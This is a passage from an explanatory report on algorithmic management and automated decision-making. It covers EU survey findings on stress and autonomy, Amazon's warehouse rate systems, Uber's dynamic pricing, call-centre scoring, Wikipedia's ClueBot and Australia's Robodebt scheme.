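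The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) found a similar spread in earlier surveys, from 14.5 per cent of firms in one to 51.3 per cent in a Eurobarometer, and advised caution in comparing them. As a rough estimate, software performs each of the most common management functions for about one in five EU employees. The share who take detailed orders from software is closer to one in ten.

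### Who these workers are

Algorithmic management has spread well beyond delivery apps. Eurofound finds that it is most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport, and among clerical workers, technicians and machine operators. It is uncommon in education, farming and construction.

In AIM-WORK, people who use a phone or tablet at work but no computer report an average of 1.6 of the eight management practices, compared with 0.9 for people who use only a computer. Phones let software direct people who move around. Vehicle trackers monitor 60 per cent of heavy-lorry drivers, against 8 per cent of all workers. In call centres, software ranks 32 per cent of workers and sets the pace for 15 per cent, three times the average, though AIM-WORK included only 69 call-centre workers.

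People who use AI in their own work are no more likely than other computer users to have software managing them. Both groups report an average of 0.87 software-based management practices. Nearly all the AI users were using chatbots they had chosen themselves, so the finding is weak evidence about AI that employers build into their management systems.

The self-employed report automatic scheduling almost as often as employees do, at 20 per cent against 24 per cent. Some of them may be plumbers who use an app to organise their own week, while others may be couriers who are independent only on paper. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues could not separate the two groups, but they suspect the second is large, partly because 4.4 per cent of the self-employed report all four kinds of monitoring and management, twice the rate among employees.

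### Strain, stress and autonomy

Eurofound compared employees by job strain, which it defines as the demands of a job exceeding its resources. Demands include time pressure and emotional burdens, while resources include autonomy, support from the organisation and the chance to use one's skills. Employees under algorithmic management reported higher demands of almost every kind, especially more intense work. They were also more likely to say that technology sets their pace and that performance targets affect how fast they work.

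The link with strain was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and weakest for task allocation. Monitoring also seemed to make strained jobs slightly worse, since employees with both reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than the separate effects would predict. Scheduling slightly softened the effects of strain, perhaps because a predictable rota helps someone whose work is hard in other ways. But this result was only marginally significant, so it could easily be chance.

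The JRC's results partly match Eurofound's. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used AIM-WORK to compare individual practices, and found that algorithmic management is associated with less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. The more practices people worked under, the worse these outcomes tended to be. But the strongest links were with software that regulates how and how fast people do their tasks, whereas Eurofound found the weakest link for software that allocates tasks.

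These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the AIM-WORK interviewers asked separately about instructions and pace, while Eurofound's measure covers only monitoring, tasks and hours. When a hospital porter's phone shows him which patient to move next, software has allocated him a task. If it also sets his route and counts down the minutes, it controls how he does the task. Software that assigns work may do little harm as long as people can decide how to do it.

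The results on monitoring are harder to reconcile. Eurofound found that performance monitoring was linked to poorer health and well-being more consistently than the other functions were. In the JRC's 2025 analysis, stress had a correlation of 0.02 with activity monitoring and −0.01 with algorithmic evaluation. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The results may differ partly because Eurofound looked at whether a program monitors people's performance, which could feel more threatening than a record of their internet use. The JRC's figures are also raw correlations across all kinds of jobs, and office workers, whose computers employers monitor most, often have good conditions in other respects.

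Nearly all the raw correlations are tiny. The one between algorithmic direction and autonomy is −0.04, so direction accounts for less than a fifth of one per cent of the variation in autonomy. The differences are larger for the 2 per cent of workers who report all four kinds of practice. Their stress is about 0.21 standard deviations higher than the average worker's, and their autonomy about 0.27 lower. If stress scores follow a bell curve, someone from this group would be more stressed than a randomly chosen worker about 56 per cent of the time. The difference is real, but too small to identify which workers are managed by software from their stress scores.

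About 9 per cent of workers, typically in offices, have both activity monitoring and algorithmic evaluation but not the full set of practices. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that these workers had about average conditions, and average or better pay and length of service. The 7 per cent with physical monitoring and algorithmic direction, who mostly do manual work, fared much worse, with high stress, little autonomy and low pay. People who used no digital tools had the lowest stress of any group, but also the lowest pay and little autonomy.

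How workers fare seems to depend as much on place as on technology. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) reports that the harmful associations occur almost exclusively in central and eastern EU countries, while results in western countries are generally neutral. It argues that labour market institutions protect western workers. Eastern Europe also has more manufacturing, which could account for some of the contrast. But Germany has a large manufacturing sector too, and relatively few of its workers are both physically monitored and directed by algorithms. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that German works councils, which represent employees within a firm, have limited these practices.

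### What managers think

Managers are more positive than workers, though not uniformly. In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers who use the tools said their own decisions had improved. They credited better information, greater speed and more autonomy for themselves. Many also reported higher job satisfaction. In the Eurobarometer, 75 per cent of the smaller firms expected AI and algorithmic management to improve job quality.

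Yet nearly two-thirds of the managers in the OECD's survey who use the tools had seen at least one problem with them. The most common, reported by 28 per cent, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Twenty-seven per cent could not follow the software's logic, and the same share thought it didn't protect workers' health adequately. American managers, whose firms use the most tools, reported problems most often, but they also commonly believed the software reduced bias. Managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to think it had no effect on bias or increased it.

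These concerns are more convincing because they come from people with some reason to defend the tools. The problem may also be worse than they report, since a manager who never questions the software's decisions would be unlikely to notice that nobody is accountable for those decisions.

### What the surveys cannot show

None of the four surveys followed the same people before and after an employer introduced the software, so a link between monitoring and stress need not mean that monitoring causes stress.

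Monitoring may look harmful simply because employers use it more in stressful jobs. For example, an employer might have 100 warehouse workers, half of them stressed, and 100 office workers, a fifth of them stressed. If it monitors 60 of the warehouse workers and 10 of the office workers, and monitoring has no effect on stress, then 32 of the 70 monitored workers (46 per cent) will be stressed, compared with 38 of the other 130 (29 per cent).

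Researchers can remove this distortion by comparing warehouse workers with one another. They have more trouble allowing for differences within an occupation, for instance if a company installs monitoring in depots that are already struggling. In finance and transport, regulations may require some of the monitoring. Surveys can also understate the harm if the people who suffer most under the software resign, leaving mainly those who can bear it.

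The survey also found that algorithmic management is slightly more common in workplaces with a trade union. Unions may be more common in the kinds of workplace that adopt such software, or the software may give workers a reason to organise. The survey data cannot show which explanation is right, and neither implies that unions encourage algorithmic management.

A worker may not know whether a person or a program wrote her rota, while her manager may not know how it feels to work under the software. Asking the same person about both the software and her stress may also exaggerate the link between them, because people who are unhappy at work may notice monitoring more. Experiments would help, but they are rare. Aloisi and De Stefano cite one that the OECD ran in three German firms on consulting workers about new technology.

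The worker surveys are also about two years old, so they predate today's more capable AI agents. The 2026 Eurobarometer is more recent but covered only firms. The results about strain would therefore not reflect how workers fare when an employer now uses a language model to assess their messages.

### How much of this is inversion?

A worker whose manager uses software to impose a pace still serves the manager, not the software. The OECD managers who said the tools gave them more autonomy seem to describe this situation. A loss of autonomy among workers may by itself mean only that the people above them have more control.

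Pace is a better indicator, especially when a program sets it and nobody on the site can change it. A device sets the pace for 5 per cent of EU workers, and some of them could be in that position. The 9 per cent or so who have either all four kinds of practice or the combination of physical monitoring and algorithmic direction are a wider group of candidates, since their conditions are clearly worse than average. They number about 18 million, based on the JRC's round figure of 200 million EU workers. But some of them no doubt have supervisors who override the software whenever it makes a mistake.

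The evidence is weakest on whether workers have a say over their targets, which matters most to the test of control. In the OECD survey, 63 per cent of firms said they consult workers or their representatives, but TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement from the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, points out that the consultations mainly involve managers. In a Finnish study for the think tank FEPS, only a minority of workers were content with what their employer told them, or thought they had any influence over how it used algorithms. According to Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, 21 per cent of EU employees have neither formal representation nor meetings where they can express their views. They would find it hard to get a bad target changed, whether software or head office set it.

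In the Eurobarometer, 90 per cent of firms said that people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated. These figures don't show how free those people are to overrule the software. The restaurant manager who won't move the waiter's shift because head office scores her on following the rota still takes the decision herself. A future survey could ask managers how often they disagreed with the software in the past month, how often they overruled it, and what happened to them when they did.

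## How does software direct work in warehouses, ride-hailing and call centres?

Surveys count management practices separately, but workers experience them as a loop. Software logs what a worker does, scores it and compares the score with a target. If the score is too low, she gets a prompt to do better, and later perhaps a penalty. She changes how she works, and the software logs that too.

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed the early research on such systems and sorted employers' uses of them into six functions. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending what to do next. They evaluate workers by recording and rating their behaviour. They discipline workers by replacing those who fall short and rewarding those who comply. The headings of direction, evaluation and discipline come from Richard Edwards, who used them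 in 1979 to describe control in factories and offices. The review appeared before employers had capable language models, but all six functions remain in use.

### One turn of the loop

In one warehouse in the review, around 2012, a program on each worker's handheld scanner recorded when she was late or searched the wrong bin, and turned these lapses into a score. Workers and managers could see throughout the day whether they were meeting their targets. If a worker's score stayed too low, the system alerted a manager, who went to correct her.

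Workers adjust their behaviour to the way the software scores them. Suppose a warehouse worker suspects that a missing item is in the next bin along. Looking there might save a customer's order, but a wrong guess counts against her, so she learns to report the item missing and move on. Her score improves, and she looks like a better worker to her manager. The lost orders appear in another department's figures, if they are recorded at all.

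Machines set the pace of factory work long before software did. Assembly lines kept workers in one place, and office supervisors judged their staff by written rules and targets. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms differ in gathering far more data and giving feedback immediately, where an office worker might have waited months for a review. Quick feedback helps workers correct mistakes, but a number on a screen doesn't give them the chance to argue about the target that an annual review did.

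Software also closely controls many skilled workers. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) surveyed almost 4,000 people who work remotely through online platforms. More than half of the software developers worked under the most intensive regime, which combines close monitoring, rankings, little choice of tasks and penalties for poor performance. Eurofound suggests that platforms control professional work this way by splitting it into small tasks that software can check.

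### Rates and idle time at Amazon

Amazon employs more than 740,000 people in over 1,000 American warehouses. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) describes three measures that the company applies to workers who have a computer at their station. The majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee wrote the report under the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders. They relied heavily on interviews with 135 workers, partly because Amazon produced only 285 documents in eighteen months.

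The first measure, the rate, is the number of tasks a worker completes in an hour. Workers reported expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for putting stock away and up to 450 for picking it. Those who sealed small packages by machine had to seal 600 an hour, which is one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

Takt time is the number of seconds between one scan and the next. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less across his whole shift, and the average included time spent stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a faulty machine. Suppose he normally scans an item every 11 seconds. Each scan puts him 2 seconds ahead, so he needs 300 scans, or 55 minutes of unbroken work, to make up for a ten-minute pause.

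Amazon also tracks "unknown idle time", when a worker is logged on but inactive, or has been logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. The committee found that Amazon had dismissed injured workers who were on approved medical leave, often because its time-tracking systems had failed.

The prompts can be very exact. A manager messaged one packer that she had averaged 262.54 boxes an hour since six that morning, which put her 8th out of 63. When workers can't keep up with the required rate, automated systems start a disciplinary process that can end in dismissal. According to the committee, workers get no bonus for beating the rate.

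Amazon has said repeatedly that it has no quotas. In its reply to the report, it says that it bases its expectations on what the team at a site is achieving each week, adjusted for things like the season, and that most people meet them. A target set this way can't be far out of reach, but it can rise gradually. Suppose (with invented figures) that ten packers average 100 boxes an hour and the site expects 90 per cent of the average. The four slowest pack 80, 85, 90 and 95, and the others pack at least 100. Suppose also that anyone less than 5 boxes above the target speeds up to get that margin. The three slowest then move up to 95, which raises the average to 103 and the target to almost 93, so all four have to speed up to keep their margin. If the others don't change, the target settles at about 94, though nobody decided to raise it. The fastest packers could bring it down again by slowing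 down together, as factory workers have often done.

### The dispute over injuries

The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries in 2023 than the warehousing average, and that in each of the past seven years Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses. The two figures are compatible because the industry average includes Amazon, whose injuries raise it. If Amazon had half of the industry's workers, an injury rate 1.9 times everyone else's would be only 31 per cent above the average.

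Amazon disputes the comparison. It prefers to compare its large warehouses, which average 1,400 employees, with others that have more than 1,000. It adds that its courier and express delivery operations had an injury rate of 6.3 in 2023, against an industry average of 9.7. Its main argument is that speed can't be causing the injuries, because injury rates fell while deliveries got faster. From 2019 to 2023, its American rate of recordable injuries, those that need more than basic first aid, fell by 28 per cent, and its rate of injuries that made a worker miss at least a day of work fell by 75 per cent.

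But Amazon also says its deliveries got faster because it moved products closer to customers, not because it pushed people harder. If so, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast people pack, and the trend doesn't show whether faster packing is dangerous.

During the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining workers who missed speed requirements and gave people more time off. An internal team, Project Soteria, found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked to keep them. Senior leaders refused, citing concerns about "negatively impacting rate/productivity and the ability to deliver on time". Amazon says that its own economists found the team's analysis flawed and that the company never used it. Much else changed in warehouses during the pandemic, so the finding needs checking. Amazon could check it by again pausing discipline for missed speed requirements at a few dozen randomly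 chosen sites.

The committee and Amazon also disagree about Project Elderwand. The committee says that the project team worked out how many times a picker could repeat the same movements in a shift before the risk of harm rose, and that Amazon decided against imposing that limit after testing its effect on customers. Amazon says that the project tested whether forced breaks would slow the work and reduce injuries, and that the breaks didn't help. Both accounts could be partly true, because a picker who hurries after each break may make as many movements as before.

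After six weeks of testimony, a judge in Washington State threw out safety citations against Amazon, ruling that the state's labour department had not proved that the pace of work was hazardous. The ruling survived an appeal. It counts against the committee's case, though less than a finding that the pace was safe would have.

The evidence on who makes the decisions is clearer. According to the committee, senior leaders weighed slower work against on-time delivery and chose delivery. A packer who skips her break to protect her takt time is therefore serving an employer that uses the software to direct her and knows roughly what it is asking of her.

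### Pay and waiting time at Uber

Uber drivers have no shift manager. In the years that Kellogg and colleagues reviewed, the app hid a passenger's destination until the driver had accepted the trip, and it queued the next trip before the current one ended. Uber says drivers now see the destination and their pay before they decide. They still can't see how Uber arrived at the offer.

Uber drivers in Britain could at first work out their pay, because the fare depended on distance and time, and Uber kept 20 per cent of it, later 25. In February 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer had extended it to the rest of the country. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, according to location, time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

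In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 1.5 million Uber trips between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, and with 258 drivers who had used their legal right to obtain their own data from Uber.

| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and before drivers' costs | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
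|---|---|---|
| Counting all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Counting only pickups and trips | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Britain's Supreme Court upheld a definition of working time in 2021 that includes waiting for trips, but Uber pays only for pickups and trips. Drivers' hourly pay fell by 3 per cent counting only pickups and trips, and by 14 per cent counting waiting as well, so most of the loss came from waiting. These figures imply that the paid share of drivers' time dropped from about 60 per cent to 53 per cent. Extra drivers on standby cost Uber very little and get passengers a car sooner. Uber could reduce the wasted hours but doesn't pay for them, as with the applicants' evenings in the example of the bad form.

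Uber's average cut per trip stayed at 25 per cent, as the company says, but its share of total fares can be higher. If Uber takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25 per cent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 per cent. Binns and colleagues found that Uber did take its largest cuts on the most expensive trips. The median cut rose to 29 per cent. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The money Uber kept for each hour a driver worked, before its other costs, rose by 38 per cent compared with 2020 to early 2022, though that earlier period includes the pandemic.

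Of 114 drivers who worked through both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Those who earned more had accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered, but the two groups did not differ clearly in experience or hours worked.

Drivers' knowledge of the job also became less useful for a time. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Data from 2021 predicted 2022 pay well, at 0.84. Data from 2022 predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average, at −54. Data from 2023 predicted 2024 pay well again, at 0.89. Pay under the new system follows patterns, so drivers may gradually learn them. But the model had more than 60 facts about each of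 a huge number of trips, and a driver has only her own experience. She would also have to relearn the patterns whenever Uber changed the system.

The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused these changes, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time, and people who sign up with a campaigning organisation may be unhappier with Uber than most. In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said it did not recognise the figures, that its share had been stable for several years, and that British drivers had taken home more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025. Uber also says every driver is guaranteed at least the national living wage, according to GPA's *[UK] Uber drivers’ earnings cut after changes to ‘dynamic pricing’ algorithm*.

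Another suspicion is that Uber learns how little each driver will accept. If one driver refuses anything under £12 for a trip and another will take £9, a company that knew this could save £3 by offering it to the second. A driver who needs the money can't afford to refuse low-paid trips to make herself look choosier. The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* reports a claim, filed in Amsterdam in 2026 on behalf of about 241,000 drivers, that Uber personalises pay in this way. Uber denies it and says that a driver's record of accepting or rejecting trips does not affect her offers. Its chief executive told investors in February 2024 about targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and behaviour, but choosing which trips to offer a driver is different from lowering the pay for them. Drivers can't establish which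 of these Uber does, though the court may be able to, and some who spoke to Binns and colleagues accepted poor trips in case a refusal counted against them.

Uber has also let software suspend and remove drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it almost €825 million for suspending drivers over suspected fraud, and suspending or removing them over low customer ratings, with no human involved in the decision, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. The fine concerns practices between 2018 and 2022, according to MLex's *Uber gets €825m GDPR fine in Netherlands over automated driver assessments* (2026). Uber has said it will appeal.

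### Scoring every call

A call-centre supervisor traditionally judges an agent by listening to a few of her calls. Software can transcribe all of them and mark each one against a checklist. It can check whether she confirmed the caller's identity and read out the legal notice, how often she interrupted, and whether she sounded impatient.

Scoring every call is fairer than scoring a sample in one respect, because a call-centre agent's results no longer depend on which calls are picked. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 calls a month and handles 30 of them badly (the figures are invented). A supervisor who listens to five at random has an 86 per cent chance of hearing no bad calls, so two equally good agents can get very different reports by luck. But software that scores every call makes its own mistakes. If it catches 27 of the 30 bad calls and wrongly fails 2 per cent of the other 970, it fails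 about 46 calls, and about 19 of them were fine.

A supervisor could correct these mistakes by listening to every failed call. At six minutes each, this would take nearly five hours a month for one agent and 69 hours for a team of 15. An employer that bought the software to save supervisors' time will be tempted to leave the scores uncorrected. Agents would then adapt to the checklist. For example, an agent who knows the software checks for an apology may apologise to a caller who only wants an address.

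There is some experimental evidence that people work differently when an AI judges them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), people did a real task online, some knowing that an AI would assess it and others expecting a human. Those with an AI assessor produced more, but their work was of lower quality than that of people who produced the same amount for a human assessor. This was true whether humans or language models graded the work. Those with an AI assessor were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models. Call-centre agents have more to lose than online participants doing a single task, so they might be more careful, or they might try harder to game the scoring.

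Software that helps agents during a conversation has a better record. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled gained only a little speed and their quality fell slightly. The agents dealt with customers by text chat and could ignore the suggestions.

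An employer can turn software's suggestions into orders by scoring workers on whether they follow them. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company that used a machine-learning model to choose which customers its salespeople should approach. The salespeople couldn't see the reasons for its choices and lost commission when it was wrong, so they pretended to comply. The company eventually fired many of them. Their conflict was still with their employer, which had chosen the model's judgement over theirs. A call-centre agent is closer to serving the software when a supervisor agrees that a call was fine but can't change its score.

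### When Wikipedia's editors met a bot

Wikipedia's volunteers dealt with a similar problem in 2010, when the site introduced ClueBot, a program that removed vandalism such as spam and deliberate falsehoods. It caught about 70 per cent of the edits identified as vandalism, but it could also remove edits that people had made in good faith.

*The rise of the bot boss* (Marquardt Hill, 2026) describes a study of the episode by Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and colleagues in *MIS Quarterly*. They analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders during the bot's approval. Editors objected to the bot's judgements. They couldn't change the program, but they could take their objections to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could raise them with the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and set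 up formal ways to challenge it. Over time, the bot made fewer errors.

The study covers a single case with no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the objections. Wikipedia's editors also had advantages that a packer or a driver lacks. They argued in public, and the site depended on volunteers who could leave without losing income. But the case shows that people can have their work judged by a bot without having to serve it, if they can reach someone with the power to change the bot.

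### How workers push back

Where no such route exists, workers look for other ways to influence the software. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) reports that platform workers fake their GPS location, reject orders strategically and swap shifts among themselves. These tricks depend on gaps in what the software monitors, and they are riskier in an ordinary workplace, where a supervisor is more likely to notice. They also tend to help only the person who uses them. If one courier fakes a position outside a busy restaurant, the courier who is really there loses the order.

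Drivers can earn more by acting together. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport switched off their apps at the same time. The software detected a shortage of cars and raised the price, and the drivers then switched their apps back on. This works as long as a higher fare means higher pay. Now that Uber sets fares and pay separately in Britain, drivers there could create a shortage and see little of the extra money.

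In the study by Binns and colleagues, 258 sets of files that drivers obtained from Uber through data requests revealed how the company divided its fares. Each set typically contained more than 40 files, with nothing to link a payment to a trip, so the researchers had to match them by timestamp. One driver could have learned little from a single set. Platforms often resist such requests, so the method needs an organisation with time and lawyers. In a case brought by Worker Info Exchange about drivers whom Uber had dismissed automatically, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that a company cannot use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain such decisions. It later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

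Workers can strike without understanding the software that directs them. The Teamsters union called strikes at several Amazon sites shortly before Christmas 2024. But a company with more than 1,000 warehouses can probably reroute many of its orders to sites that aren't on strike, so strikers at a few sites have less power than their numbers would otherwise give them.

### Employer or software?

Kellogg and colleagues draw on labour process theory, which studies work as a contest between managers, who try to get more value from workers' labour, and workers, who defend their independence. From this point of view, talk of serving the software is a distraction, because its design follows from the interests of the employers who choose it. Uber keeps drivers waiting because waiting costs it little, and Amazon measures seconds because it sells fast delivery. Secrecy can also be useful to a company,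 since drivers who don't know its cut can't easily bargain over it.

*When Algorithms Delegate to Humans*, a study of Uber based on patents and interviews with drivers and passengers, finds that the company's algorithms depend on contributions from many people, such as passengers' ratings, to assign work. This makes them less independent than they appear to drivers.

The main reply is that an employer's interest explains why it adopted a system, but not always what the system does on a particular day. Kellogg and colleagues list three sources of opacity: companies keep their methods secret, most workers lack the technical knowledge to follow them, and even specialists cannot understand some machine-learning models. A company could end the secrecy and train its staff, but it may still have no one who can explain a particular output of a complex model, even if it wants to.

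Dependence on software can also leave people unable to work without it. Amazon's warehouses stored goods wherever there was space, and a software system tracked each item. This used the shelves well, but when the system broke down, workers had no way to find anything, and presumably neither did their managers. The Decision Lab's *Why do we keep handing more decisions to AI?* mentions a 2026 paper by Yang, who argues that handing personnel decisions to AI agents removes the slack that line managers provide, including small favours such as letting someone leave early for a sick child. The argument is plausible but theoretical, and Riso and colleagues find that in ordinary workplaces algorithms more often support managers than replace them.

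The Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber's drivers were employees, treating the company's algorithmic management as a "modern relationship of authority", as Eurofound reports. In January 2026 the Court of Appeal rejected employee status for drivers as a group, according to Eurofound (2026). Uber and some of its drivers had argued that drivers were independent entrepreneurs. Uber decides how the app sets drivers' pay, so the software is not their boss even if they are legally independent.

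The labour-studies answer seems right about the people at the top of these companies. Amazon's leaders suspended discipline for slow work during the pandemic and then restored it, so they clearly controlled the system. The answer is less convincing about the people below them. A shift manager who thinks a packer's target is unreasonable may have no more power over it than the packer, and a suspended driver may not find anyone to ask. In both cases, the company chose this arrangement and could give them access to someone with the authority to change a score.

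## What happens to citizens when public offices run on automated decisions?

A tenant who needs help with her rent has only one council to apply to, whereas a driver who dislikes Uber's app can look for other work. Public offices can also fine people and demand money back. Citizens therefore depend heavily on the office having staff who can recognise an unusual case and have the power to act on it.

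### How officials bend a rule

In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal with the public directly and have considerable discretion, the freedom to decide how a rule applies to each case. No set of rules can cover every situation, so Lipsky argued that much of public policy is "made in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers".

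*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials handled student grants in the Netherlands. They knew most of their students, since the group changed little from year to year, and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. If a student's parents ran a small shop and kept poor accounts, an official would estimate their income. But officials also decided that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that he could pay for his own education.

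### When the decision moves into the software

The student grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. Standard letters needed standard categories of decision, and once the categories were fixed, officials had to collect only the facts that fitted them. By the early 1980s, they did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that staff just typed in the forms, and a person considered the case only if the student objected.

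Bovens and Zouridis call the last stage of this process a system-level bureaucracy. Its most important employees design and maintain the software, and nobody routinely handles individual cases. The designers now exercise discretion, because laws are vaguer than programs and someone has to decide what each term means. The designers of the student grants system built in a reading of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects everyone the rule covers, not just the people one caseworker deals with.

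Dutch speeding fines changed in the same way. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. At first the notice didn't give the agency's telephone number. The law no longer allowed a fine to be reduced because of a missing sign.

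A language model could now read a driver's letter about the missing sign and check it against the road authority's records, but under that law the fine would stay the same.

Automation also ended some bad judgements, such as those officials made by looking out of the window to see who had come by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists, fully supported them. Most of the errors occurred where the software covered only part of a decision and officials relied on it too much. An official who assumes that the software has checked everything is therefore not much of a safeguard.

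### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), from a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, explains how it worked.

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that help comes when she earns little. The welfare agency compared the income people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given. It then treated the average as her actual income in every fortnight and calculated a debt from it.

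In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A woman claims it while she is out of work for the first half of the financial year, then stops claiming when she starts earning A$2,000 a fortnight in a shop. The shop reports paying her A$26,000 during the year.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
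| Her real earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Her earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due according to the average | A$75 | Not claimed |

She received exactly what the law allowed, but the average makes it look as though she got A$425 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in all. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring her bill to almost A$6,080. If the shop had given the dates she worked there, the software would have found no debt, but employers only had to state the financial year.

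Income averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, social security expert Peter Whiteford says robodebt assumed that many people on benefits had such stable earnings, although experts had long known otherwise.

Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked their employer for details. Robodebt started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and left recipients to prove they owed nothing. Recipients might need payslips from five years earlier, although the agency's own website had told people to keep them for only six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business.

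The agency left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Some of the others had moved house and never saw the letter, and the software averaged their income anyway. Many people who did reply confirmed their employer's figure, as the letter asked, because it was correct for the year. Nobody had warned them that the agency would then average it. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the inquiry also heard that the agency refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements.

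In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and in February 2015 officials told ministers that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said that no new law was necessary. The wider package of welfare measures was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

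Australia's Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years. The government ended it only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission also records that the government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, and that in 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging.

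The policy paper *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government claimed A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts from about 433,000 people and pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement that will pay A$475 million to about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above what the whole package was supposed to save.

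Robodebt used no advanced AI and made its central mistake with division a clerk could have done by hand. Automation let the government repeat the mistake on a huge scale, but people chose the method, moved the burden of proof and kept the scheme going when they had good reason to stop it. A more capable program following the same instructions would have produced the same false debts.

Robodebt is a strong case of inversion, because income averaging defeated the purpose of the benefit. As at Amazon, the people at the top controlled the system. But a compliance officer was in much the same position as Amazon's shift managers when she could see that a debt was wrong and had orders to send the caller back to the website.

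Australians still use Robodebt as a warning. In November 2026, critics compared the tax office's "nudge" letters about employers' overdue retirement contributions to it. *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations* (Tse, 2026) reports that the treasurer confirmed a pause in the letters, while the tax office pointed to the A$2.2 billion it had collected. Collecting a large sum doesn't prove that a method is fair, since Robodebt also brought in money before a court ruled against it.

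### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

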